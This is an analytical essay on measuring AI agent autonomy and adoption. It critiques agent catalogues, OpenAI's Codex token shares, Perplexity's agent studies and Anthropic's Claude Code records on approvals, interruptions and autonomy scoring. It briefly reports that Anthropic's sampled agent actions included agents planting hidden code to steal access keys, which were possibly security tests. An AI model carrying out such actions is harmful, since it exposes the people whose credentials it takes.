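Cihon and colleagues also conclude that developers mostly keep the framework's default settings. If so, anyone tracking agents should watch the defaults of popular frameworks. But the scores don't fit this conclusion very well, because AutoGen runs code in a container by default, and seven of the ten applications got the highest level for environment, which the researchers assigned when the container was switched off.

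### What an inspector cannot learn from code

An agent's code usually contains several permission modes, and each user's choice among them is stored elsewhere. A reviewer can see that a coding agent has a mode in which it never asks for approval, and whether that mode is the default, but not how many people turn it on. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes product-level permissions, which are the same for everyone, from user-level permissions, which each person can set. It surveys 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions, compares them with five commercial agents, and finds sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. As user-level permissions spread, reviewers will learn less about actual autonomy from the code that all users share.

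Counting approvals isn't enough to grade an agent's autonomy either. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. The answer may depend on what the agent does between approvals. Code inspection also leaves out the model. If a developer switches to a stronger model, the agent may finish jobs it used to abandon, even if the orchestration code stays the same.

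Cihon and colleagues hoped that AI could help grade every open-source AutoGen application. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) have since published a much larger inspection, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They examined the code, settings, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. They recorded what each agent could do and which controls its developers had built, but didn't grade autonomy.

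In 148 of the projects, the model could choose commands that might alter the machine it ran on. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 103 could isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. These figures and the earlier finding that seven out of ten applications never consult the user can both be true, because the samples are different and Dai and colleagues counted any control present in a project without testing whether it worked. A project could therefore have an approval control and still run without asking the user. A control may also cover only one route to an action. Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, can act through a command line, a browser and outside extensions, and 152 of the 157 projects had overlapping routes of this kind.

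### The first AI Agent Index

Most developers of commercial agents keep their code private, so a catalogue of these agents has to rely on documents. *The AI Agent Index* covers 67 systems as of December 31, 2024. Its compilers filled in 33 fields for each system from public information, then sent the drafts to the developers, 36% of whom replied. Companies made 49 of the systems, and academic groups made 18. Fifty specialised in software engineering or operating computers. The compilers found a published safety policy for only 13.

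They included only systems with meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT running GPT-4o, so searching the web and summarising the results wasn't enough. They also left out most frameworks for building agents, systems that couldn't handle a diverse range of tasks, and many customer-service products.

About half of the 67 systems first came out in the second half of 2024, and the compilers concluded that developers were releasing agents at a steadily increasing rate. That may well be true, but part of the increase could come from another of their rules, which excluded systems that were obsolete by the end of the year. Suppose developers release 40 systems every half-year from the start of 2023, and half of the surviving systems become obsolete in each later half-year. At the end of 2024, the catalogue would contain the 40 newest systems and 20, 10 and 5 from the earlier periods. The newest would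 make up 53% of the total even though the release rate never changed. Real systems probably become obsolete more slowly, so some of the increase is likely to be genuine. To measure it, the compilers would need to include the obsolete systems.

### The 2025 edition

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cover fewer systems in more detail. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30: twelve chat products with tools, five agents that operate a browser or a device, and thirteen platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Each has 45 fields of information. The inclusion rules changed considerably:

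| | First edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date of snapshot | December 31, 2024 | December 31, 2025 |
| Agency | Meaningfully more than ChatGPT with GPT-4o | At least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale; at least three tool calls without the user; able to choose tools and make changes on a computer; copes with new and loosely specified tasks |
| Importance | No general minimum | At least one of: 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars; a developer worth $1 billion; a developer in certain industry or transparency groups |
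| Availability | Products and open-source systems, plus a few that leading companies had only announced | Open to the public and usable without programming skills |
| Specialised agents | Many included | Excluded unless they can also do general tasks |

The threshold for autonomy is less precise than it looks because Staufer and colleagues equate level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is a collaborator, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.3, where people make only the critical decisions. A coding agent that works through every step with a programmer would meet the first definition but probably not the second.

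Chat assistants were rated at levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of autonomy, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while someone was designing an agent, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, started by an event such as a new email. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

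The rating for browser agents is too general. Staufer and colleagues found that users had no easy way to intervene in two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, but their chart puts a third, OpenAI's Atlas, at levels 2 to 4. Many products span several levels. Claude Code ranges from level 1, when it only makes plans, to level 4, when it approves its own actions. Perplexity's ordinary search is at level 2 and its deep research feature is at level 5.

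These ratings come from documents, demonstrations and the products' interfaces. The researchers ran no experiments, and even for open-source agents they read the documentation rather than the code. When a platform could produce many different agents, they rated the most capable one that a customer could readily set up, so the ratings for those platforms are closer to an upper limit than to typical use.

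The documents were least informative about safety. Of 240 safety fields (eight for each of the 30 products), 135 had no public information. The share of empty fields was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Twenty-five of the 30 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. An empty field means the researchers found nothing, so a company may have run tests and kept them private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

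The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page also lists 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy", of which only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself as well as its model. The page reports that autonomy levels are rising along with the number of releases. The index offers little support for this, because its first edition didn't record autonomy levels and its second rated every product at a single date. The newer browser agents do have high ratings, but rating the older products as they were a year earlier would make a rise easier to establish.

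### How a changed rule can create or hide a trend

It would be misleading to compare only the totals, 67 and 30, and conclude that more than half of the world's AI agents had disappeared in a year. A hypothetical market shows how such comparisons can mislead. Its specialised agents are all at autonomy level 2, its general agents are all at level 4, and both groups grow by half.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
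|---|---|---|
| Specialised agents (level 2) | 40 | 60 |
| General agents (level 4) | 20 | 30 |
| Catalogue of all agents | 60, of which 33% at level 4 | 90, of which 33% at level 4 |
| Catalogue of general agents only | 20, of which 100% at level 4 | 30, of which 100% at level 4 |

If the compilers used either rule in both years, they would correctly report that the number of agents had grown by half and that the share at level 4 had stayed the same. If they counted all agents in year 1 and only general ones in year 2, they would wrongly report that the number had halved, from 60 to 30, and that the share at level 4 had tripled.

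The real figures on open code are a similar case. In the first edition, 33 of 67 systems (49%) had released their code. In the second, seven of 30 (23%) had made their agent software open source. More than half of this apparent fall comes from dropping academic systems, because the second edition's rules favour large companies. In the first edition, 16 of the 18 academic systems had released their code, compared with 17 of the 49 company-made systems (35%). The remaining difference could reflect the other new rules, slightly different definitions of openness, or a real change. Staufer and colleagues also attribute the drop in developers' response rate, from 36% to 23%, to the loss of academic groups, which had been especially likely to reply.

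Changing the scoring rules can also change how individual products rank. Uncaged Minds' *What is Agenticness, anyway?* (2026) ranks 18 coding agents, one of which rose from fourth to joint first after the author added a ninth dimension and tightened two others.

Even under a fixed rule, the catalogue can grow without any agent gaining new capabilities. If the next edition keeps the threshold of 10,000 searches, more agents will pass it as public interest in AI grows, and rising share prices will push more developers past $1 billion.

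The best remedy is to apply the old and new rules to the same year, which would show how much of the difference comes from the rules. Staufer and colleagues published the names of all 95 candidates, which would help with this. But they found the candidates partly by asking AI research tools for the most significant agents, so the list is probably missing small academic systems like those in the first edition. The two editions also share only nine unaltered fields.

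### What is on offer and what people use

The catalogues are most useful as a record of which agents are available and what they can do. A buyer or regulator can learn, for example, that 20 of the 30 products in the 2025 edition have a documented way for users to pause or stop them, and that four others that act autonomously have none documented. Repeating the check each year with the same rules would show whether products with more powers were coming onto the market.

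They are much less useful for measuring how far agents have spread. ChatGPT gets one entry, and so does a business platform with a tiny fraction of its users. The 2025 edition records how often people search for each product, but this measures interest rather than use. Employees may use an agent every day inside their company's software without searching for it. The rule against specialised agents excludes GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two well-known coding products, and the rule on public availability excludes agents that AI companies use only internally.

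The catalogues also don't record which of a product's modes people choose. Claude Code's entry would be "level 1 to level 4" whether 1% or 90% of its users let it work without approval.

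## How much AI use is agentic: usage records from OpenAI and Perplexity

Companies that run AI agents know how many customers use each product and how much work it does each time, which a catalogue cannot record. OpenAI has published enough of its records to calculate an agentic share, the part of all AI use that is agentic. Among its business customers in June 2026, that share was 17% when counted by people and 63% when counted by tokens. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, has published comparisons between its agents and its ordinary search product.

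### Treating Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational

The most detailed figures come from Johnston and colleagues, who studied three groups of people using OpenAI's products up to June 11, 2026. Individual users have personal accounts, free or paid, and organisational users have business or enterprise accounts. The third group is OpenAI's own staff, who can use as much AI as they like, know the models well and share advice about them. The study presents the staff as a preview of agentic work elsewhere once the obstacles to using AI are gone. This may overestimate future use elsewhere, because OpenAI, unlike most employers, sells the tool it wants its staff to adopt.

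Language models sorted the requests by type of task and inferred users' occupations from their requests or job titles. The researchers didn't read customers' messages. The figures on types of task come from 4% of outside users, while those on the size of tasks come from only 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train on their data.

Johnston and colleagues calculated the agentic share using the simplest rule available, counting everything in Codex as agentic and everything in ChatGPT as conversational. They admit that the line is blurrier than this. In the week before June 11, only 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns did too.

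The second group could easily be larger. Suppose people take ten turns in ChatGPT for every turn in Codex. About 60 of every 100 Codex turns use a tool, as do about 219 of every 1,000 ChatGPT turns. The agentic share of all turns is then 9% when counted by product and 25% when counted by tool use, and more than three quarters of the turns that use a tool are in ChatGPT. Fewer than 1% of individual users had opened Codex in the previous four weeks, so their actual ratio of ChatGPT to Codex turns may well be higher than ten to one.

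Tool use isn't a better rule, because a single web search counts as tool use, and most people wouldn't call a chatbot that looks up a train time an agent. Everyone who applies the rule based on products at least gets the same answer, and the rule works for tracking a trend as long as the products stay the same.

Both rules can misclassify people because OpenAI sees only how they use its own products. Someone who chats with ChatGPT but programs with Claude Code looks purely conversational in these records, while someone who chats with Claude and programs with Codex looks purely agentic. If programmers moved from Claude Code to Codex, OpenAI's agentic share would rise even though nobody had changed how they work.

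All six authors are affiliated with OpenAI. Three also hold university posts, and two of those three worked on the study as paid contractors. OpenAI's chief financial officer was among the staff who reviewed it. These ties are a weak reason to doubt a simple count, such as how many customers opened Codex in a given month. They matter more for the choice of headline numbers, because the records support several very different ones.

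### How the share depends on the unit

For the four weeks up to June 11, Johnston and colleagues give the agentic share in two units:

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The first column counts anyone who used Codex at least once, whether for one question or hundreds of jobs. The second pools all the text the two products generated for each group, so the people who used them to generate the most text have the most weight.

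The agentic share of tokens can be very different from the share of people who use agents. In a hypothetical group of ten people, nine only chat and generate 1,000 tokens each a month, while the tenth only uses an agent and generates 91,000. Agentic use then accounts for 91% of the group's 100,000 tokens, but only 10% of the people use an agent. A third measure, the average of each person's own agentic share, also gives 10%.

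The three measures also respond differently to change:

| What happens | By users | Average of users' own shares | By pooled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| The agent user's output doubles | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| One chat user switches to the agent, still generating 1,000 tokens | 20% | 20% | 92% |
| All nine chat users move a tenth of their tokens to the agent | 100% | 19% | 92% |

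In the last row, everyone has started using an agent, yet the pooled share has hardly moved. In the second row, the share rises by four points even though no one new has tried an agent. The pooled share is therefore a poor measure of how far agents have spread. The number of users is a better one, but it can make a brief trial look like a change of habits.

The real figures for particular jobs show the same pattern as the invented ones. Among organisational users, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. If each engineer had used only Codex or only ChatGPT, these figures would mean that the average Codex engineer generated about 21 times as many tokens as the average ChatGPT engineer. For legal staff, the ratio would be about 11.

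Part of the difference between users comes from how agents work. A chatbot writes one answer to a question about a failing test, while a coding agent on the same job produces output with every tool call and edit. Codex's share of tokens would therefore exceed its share of users even if everyone brought the same jobs to both products. People who adopt Codex also tend to be heavier AI users already, which widens the gap.

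The measures show the same upward trend. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active organisational users who used Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% by the time of the study. The average engineer's share in these organisations quintupled between the start of 2026 and June.

The change was faster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025 and more than 85% by June 2026. The legal and recruiting teams were close to zero in January, reached about 20% in early April, and rose to about 75% within a month. That jump coincided with a company-wide campaign to use Codex, which included training sessions, so it reflects the employer's push as much as the product's appeal.

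Growth rates are even easier to misread than shares, because a group that starts very small can grow by a large multiple and still be small. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through organisational accounts grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. If the agent users at a firm go from one lawyer and 100 engineers to 100 lawyers and 500 engineers, the number of lawyers has grown 100-fold and the number of engineers only fivefold, but engineers make up 400 of the 499 new users.

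### How much work people hand over

To measure depth of use, Johnston and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5 mini, the transcripts of Codex conversations and asked it to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. By these estimates, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

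More frequent use of Codex could in principle account for the whole rise in these shares. Suppose one request in every 100 is an eight-hour job. Someone who makes two requests a month has about a 2% chance of making at least one such request, while someone who makes 30 has about a 26% chance.

The eight-hour figures support the view that people have begun to delegate larger jobs as well as more of them. If all users were alike and the mix of requests had stayed the same, 2.8 times as many requests per user would explain the rise in the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%, but it would have lifted the eight-hour share only from 2.1% to about 6%, far short of the actual 25.6%. This is a rough check, because real users aren't all alike.

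The estimates of human time are rough too. To test the classifier, the researchers gave it 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and compared its estimates with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The correlation was 0.65, which is high enough to tell easy problems from hard ones. The estimates were usually longer than the solvers' times, but those solvers are exceptionally quick. The test gives little support to the eight-hour threshold in particular, because a self-contained programming puzzle is very unlike a day's work on a company's software. OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

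The classifier judges the request, so an eight-hour job counts even if Codex did it badly. The rise is therefore evidence about what people are willing to delegate, but not about whether agents complete such jobs, which is a question of practicality.

Running time is a more direct measure of how much the agent does. Johnston and colleagues added up the time that each person's Codex turns were active during a day. They ignored any gap of more than 30 minutes, since the agent was probably waiting for the user. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of Codex work. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes the time of every agent working in parallel.

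Outside OpenAI, the totals were much lower, and the median user ran Codex only occasionally during the day. The heaviest outside users increased their use but did not catch up with OpenAI's staff. At the 99th percentile, daily running time rose by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals over the period studied, while OpenAI's heaviest users increased theirs by nearly 88% in about two months.

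A daily running time of six hours could come from one agent working for six hours, three agents working for two hours each, or 100 short requests. The measure also leaves out turns that involve no person, such as those a script launches in batches, which are arguably the most autonomous use. Anthropic's records on Claude Code are more informative about the length of single turns.

The researchers measured how many Codex agents each user ran at once by finding the largest number of turns in different conversations that overlapped by more than 30 seconds during one week. Among customers outside OpenAI, about 67% of organisational users and 64% of individual users never had two running at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

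The study also treats the use of "skills" as a sign of depth. Skills are saved instructions that let a user hand over the same kind of job repeatedly without re-explaining it. The share of active Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. These figures include the use of preinstalled skills, such as image generation, so they overstate how many people have turned their own routines into skills.

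### OpenAI's enterprise and European figures

OpenAI has continued to publish agentic shares since the study, nearly always in tokens. *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens across the two products in June 2026, and describes this as enterprise use becoming more agentic. This is fair if "use" means volume of text, but readers could easily think it means that most employees now work with agents, when fewer than one in five organisational users had opened Codex in four weeks.

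The same publication shows that firms contribute unevenly to the total. Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. In January, firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, and by June the ratio was 8.3. A share pooled across firms therefore depends heavily on the top firms, and it can rise while the typical firm's use barely changes.

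OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, because a short response can be worth more than a long one. Token counts also include wasted work, so an agent that takes a wrong approach and starts again may generate twice as many tokens as one that gets it right the first time. A more competent model could therefore reduce the agentic share while doing the same work better. The Next Web, a technology news site, notes that the Codex study has no data on whether agents improved the quality of people's output or cut the total time a job took. Checking and testing what an agent has written can use up much of the time it saved.

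Figures that OpenAI released in October 2026 show that agents accounted for 55% of its EU business customers' output tokens by the end of September, according to TechRadar's *The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic*. The share ranged from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. TechRadar notes that these percentages measure tokens, not the proportion of companies that use agents. In a small country with few business accounts, a handful of busy software firms could produce a very high share, so the ranking of countries is weak evidence of how common agents are in each.

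The 55% for Europe and the 64% from June use different definitions of agentic use, so the gap between them doesn't show that Europe is behind or that agentic use has fallen. In June, OpenAI counted only Codex as agentic. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe*, the European figure counts both Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for delegating office tasks that OpenAI launched in July. The European sample also combines Enterprise accounts with Business accounts.

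A new label can raise the agentic share without any change in behaviour. For example, a firm might generate 400 tokens in Codex and 600 in ChatGPT, 100 of which come from ChatGPT running code and browsing the web to finish a job. If staff move that job to ChatGPT Work when it appears, the firm's agentic share rises from 40% to 50%, although the AI system does the same work as before. The share could also fall without any change in behaviour if a company merges its agent into its chatbot and stops reporting them separately. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT and Codex under a single executive in May 2026 as part of a plan for one agentic platform. If the products merge, the rule that Johnston and colleagues used will no longer be available, and OpenAI will have to classify individual turns or tasks.

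The European report includes one measure of spread, the number of people at small and medium-sized businesses who use agents each week. That number grew more than eightfold between early May and October 5. Much of the growth followed the launch of ChatGPT Work, so some of it may be the relabelling just described, but an eightfold rise is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. According to Adnkronos' *IA agentica nell'Unione Europea, crescono le PMI ma resta il divario*, the report defines a small or medium-sized business as an organisation with up to 200 associated users. This seems to describe the size of the account rather than the company. If so, a corporation that bought 150 accounts for one department would count as a small business.

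### Perplexity's stricter definition

Perplexity's researchers classify each request separately. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Yonack and colleagues studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can book flights, send emails and fill in forms. They count a request as agentic only if the agent takes control of the browser or acts in another application, such as a calendar. Searching the web or running a calculation doesn't qualify, because these tools return information without changing the outside world. Under this rule, much of ChatGPT's tool use would not count as agentic.

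The rule is stricter than counting tools, but it still includes some modest tasks. Of the agentic requests, 6.7% involved summarising or analysing research material, and 6.4% involved searching for or filtering products. In these cases the agent operated the browser, but the user wanted information.

The count also depends on Comet's classifier, which switches the agent on when it predicts that a request calls for action. In Perplexity's tests, about 10% of the requests it picked out didn't call for action, and it missed about 10% of those that did. If Perplexity adjusted the classifier to switch the agent on more readily, the number of agentic requests would rise immediately.

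The study covers hundreds of millions of requests between July 9 and October 22, 2025, excluding business customers. Productivity tasks made up 36% of agentic requests and learning and research 21%, and 55% of requests were for personal purposes. Use was much less centred on software than it is in Codex, so the most common agentic tasks depend a good deal on the company studied.

Yang and colleagues also found that early users were more active. The average person in the first group, which got access to Comet from July 9, was about twice as likely to have used the agent as the average person who got access when it opened to everyone on October 2, and had made nine times as many agentic requests. They see this as typical of new technologies, whose early adopters tend to be the keenest. But the ninefold difference is weaker evidence of more intensive use than it appears, because the first group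 had up to 15 weeks to make requests and the last group only three. Nine times as many requests over five times as many days is less than twice as many per day. The first group also consisted largely of people paying $200 a month, along with some from a waiting list.

### The same request to a search engine and an agent

People tend to give agents harder jobs than they give chatbots, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the difference in activity comes from the product. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, found a way round this. Perplexity Computer is an agent that carries out whole projects, and Perplexity Search answers questions. The researchers looked for cases where the same person had opened a session in each with an almost identical request, and found 10,000 such pairs. The lead author's blog post on the study, *How AI Agents Reshape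 Knowledge Work*, by jeremyzyang, gives further results:

| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average machine work per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Sessions that paused to ask the user something | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user interrupted | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Sessions that acted through a link to another application | 1.8% | 7.9% |

This is good evidence that the product makes a large difference to depth, since the users and the opening requests were the same. But it covers only requests that people made to both products. Some of these people may have been trying the two out. Others may have turned to Computer because they were unhappy with the results from Search, in which case the sample would include a disproportionate number of tasks that suit an agent.

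The researchers call the 26 minutes autonomous work, but Computer stopped to consult the user in 38% of its sessions (second row of the table), most often to ask for approval. It was much less independent than Search per session but about equal per minute of machine work, with both having roughly 1.5 sessions containing a pause for every 100 minutes. Some sessions may have included several pauses, so Computer could have been less independent by time as well.

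Users interrupted the two products about equally often, and jeremyzyang concludes that people largely trust Computer to finish what it starts. That may be right, but interrupting an agent requires some attention, and someone who starts a 26-minute job and walks away won't stop it whatever it does.

The study's best-known claim is that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36. The researchers estimated the 269 minutes without timing anyone. They assumed that someone with only Search would do every remaining step by hand, and they assigned a human time to each of the agent's actions. The 36 minutes appear to be the agent's 26 plus ten that they assumed the user would spend supervising it. In their tests of these assumptions, Computer stayed faster on average even when they cut the human times to a seventh. So Computer probably saves time, provided that the person would have done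 the task at all and that the agent's work was good enough to keep.

The evidence on that last point is thin. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from what users did next, such as repeating a request or complaining of an error, and found it after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to Search. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* objects that this method counts a user who accepts a polished but faulty report as satisfied. It adds that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study compares only Perplexity's own products, one of which is a paid upgrade from the other. These are good reasons not to treat the savings as typical of agents in general. They cast less doubt on the running times, which come directly from the logs.

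People who started using Computer later made more Search requests per day than similar people who hadn't. If using agents leads people to ask more questions as well as delegate more tasks, the agentic share of their use may not rise. Someone who goes from 10 agent tasks and 90 searches a month to 20 tasks and 180 searches has doubled their use of agents, but their agentic share is still 10%.

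## How much independence users give agents: Anthropic's usage records

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic timed Claude Code's turns to measure how long it works before a person steps in. OpenAI's figures for Codex, which add up an agent's running time over a day, don't show this. Anthropic's study also covers how often users let Claude Code act without approval, how often they interrupt it, and how independently other companies' agents appear to act when they run on Claude.

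### Whole sessions and isolated tool calls

The most detailed records in the study come from Claude Code. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can follow a session from the first request to the last and see when and why the agent stopped. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, so these records provide little information about agents in other fields.

For a broader view, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to send requests from their own software to Claude. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job, so it examined each tool call separately, with the accompanying instructions and conversation. For example, it could see an agent issue a refund without knowing whether that step came early or late in the job.

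Sampling tool calls also gives more weight to jobs that use many calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of jobs could be much smaller. If coding jobs took 20 calls on average and all other jobs took five, coding would make up half of the calls but only a fifth of the jobs.

For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read customers' records. They had Claude classify the records and then studied the grouped results, so most findings beyond simple timing depend on Claude's judgement.

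### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In this study, a turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. By early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, had nearly doubled to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable.

The longest turns then got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people had come back from the holidays and replaced their hobby projects with narrower work tasks. It also points out that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which alone could noticeably lower the 99.9th percentile. If the newcomers doubled the number of turns and none of their turns ran long, the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th, even if the existing users carried on as before.

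Anthropic focuses most on the longest turns because it thinks they show where autonomy is heading, but a turn can also be long because the agent is waiting or repeating a fruitless check. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, the research blog of a company that analyses software teams' work, reports on Claude Code sessions at client firms in the spring of 2026. The 99.9th percentile for turn length was 94 minutes, including idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and another restarted every ten minutes to look for something and produced nothing. Anthropic also measures elapsed time, so slow tests will lengthen the turns it records too.

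The same blog gives a median of one minute, but the formula adds a minute to every turn, so no turn can be shorter than that. The median's closeness to Anthropic's 45 seconds is therefore not evidence that the two agree.

jellyfishresearch also found that people were actively involved for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with only 9% of the turns in the shortest group. Some of this difference is simple arithmetic. A minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one, so a long turn will nearly always look lightly supervised.

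### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

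Anthropic explains these trends as a change in how people supervise, so an interruption need not be a sign of distrust. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before the agent takes it. If they let the agent run without approving each step, they have to stop it midway when it goes wrong.

The increase in automatic approval probably isn't the only cause of the rise in interruptions. It could account for the whole rise if people interrupted 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. Going from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. But a gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, for example, or be better at noticing when the agent is going wrong.

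Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to steadily growing trust, but the data may also reflect differences between users. Everyone in this analysis had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Following the same users from their 50th session to their 750th would separate the two explanations.

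Anthropic also sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent. Its sample of 500,000 interruptions supports this only in part. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users either had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The records can't show how many mistakes these users missed.

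Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such approvals do create friction, but comparing safety would require data on how much harm each style of supervision prevents. Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise after the fact, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

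Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for a password or other access (12%), and to get approval (11%). Each question ends a turn, so training a model to ask more questions would shorten its turns even if users gave it just as much freedom.

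Claude Code now starts in automatic mode, so a later jump in the figure for automatic approval wouldn't show that users had become more trusting.

### Scoring tool calls for autonomy and risk

API records don't include customers' approval settings, so Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one that it is operating independently. A risk score of 1 means that nothing much would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores:

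| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for a user | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Routine system checks need hardly any planning but get the same autonomy score as stealing keys, so the scores don't measure agency as a whole. Anthropic believes that many of the thefts among the riskiest actions were security tests, and it can't tell whether the trades in that group really took place.

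Anthropic left Claude to score actions from 1 to 10 using its general judgement, without defining what each score means, so that Claude could consider things the researchers hadn't thought of. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions with each other than for judging any one action. Anyone tracking them over several years would also have to keep the same version of Claude as the rater, or have both the old and new versions score the same sample.

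Claude also judged whether a person was involved in each tool call, and found apparent involvement in 73% of them. The researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates an online forum reads messages from people who aren't directing it.

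Since nearly all the mistakes go in one direction, 73% is an upper bound on the share of tool calls that involve a person. If a tenth of the calls Claude labeled as involving a person were mislabeled, the true share would be about 66%. But the bound applies only to involvement visible in the requests. A customer's staff might review everything an agent produces before it goes out, and Anthropic would have no record of it.

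The classifications also suggest that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible, like emailing a customer.

Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls for highly complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest goals. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, average human involvement will fall as customers give agents bigger jobs, even if they supervise each kind of job as closely as before.

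### Who decides what the agent does

A user can approve every action without having chosen any of them, so approval rates don't show who is directing the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

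On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A programmer with a failing test might decide to fix the program rather than the test, and leave Claude to work out where and how. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions. The average was about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

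Experts got 12 actions out of each prompt, compared with five for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who can't program may still be an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in the work or the model. After Anthropic adjusted for these, along with the month and the user's occupation, each step up its five-level scale of expertise went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

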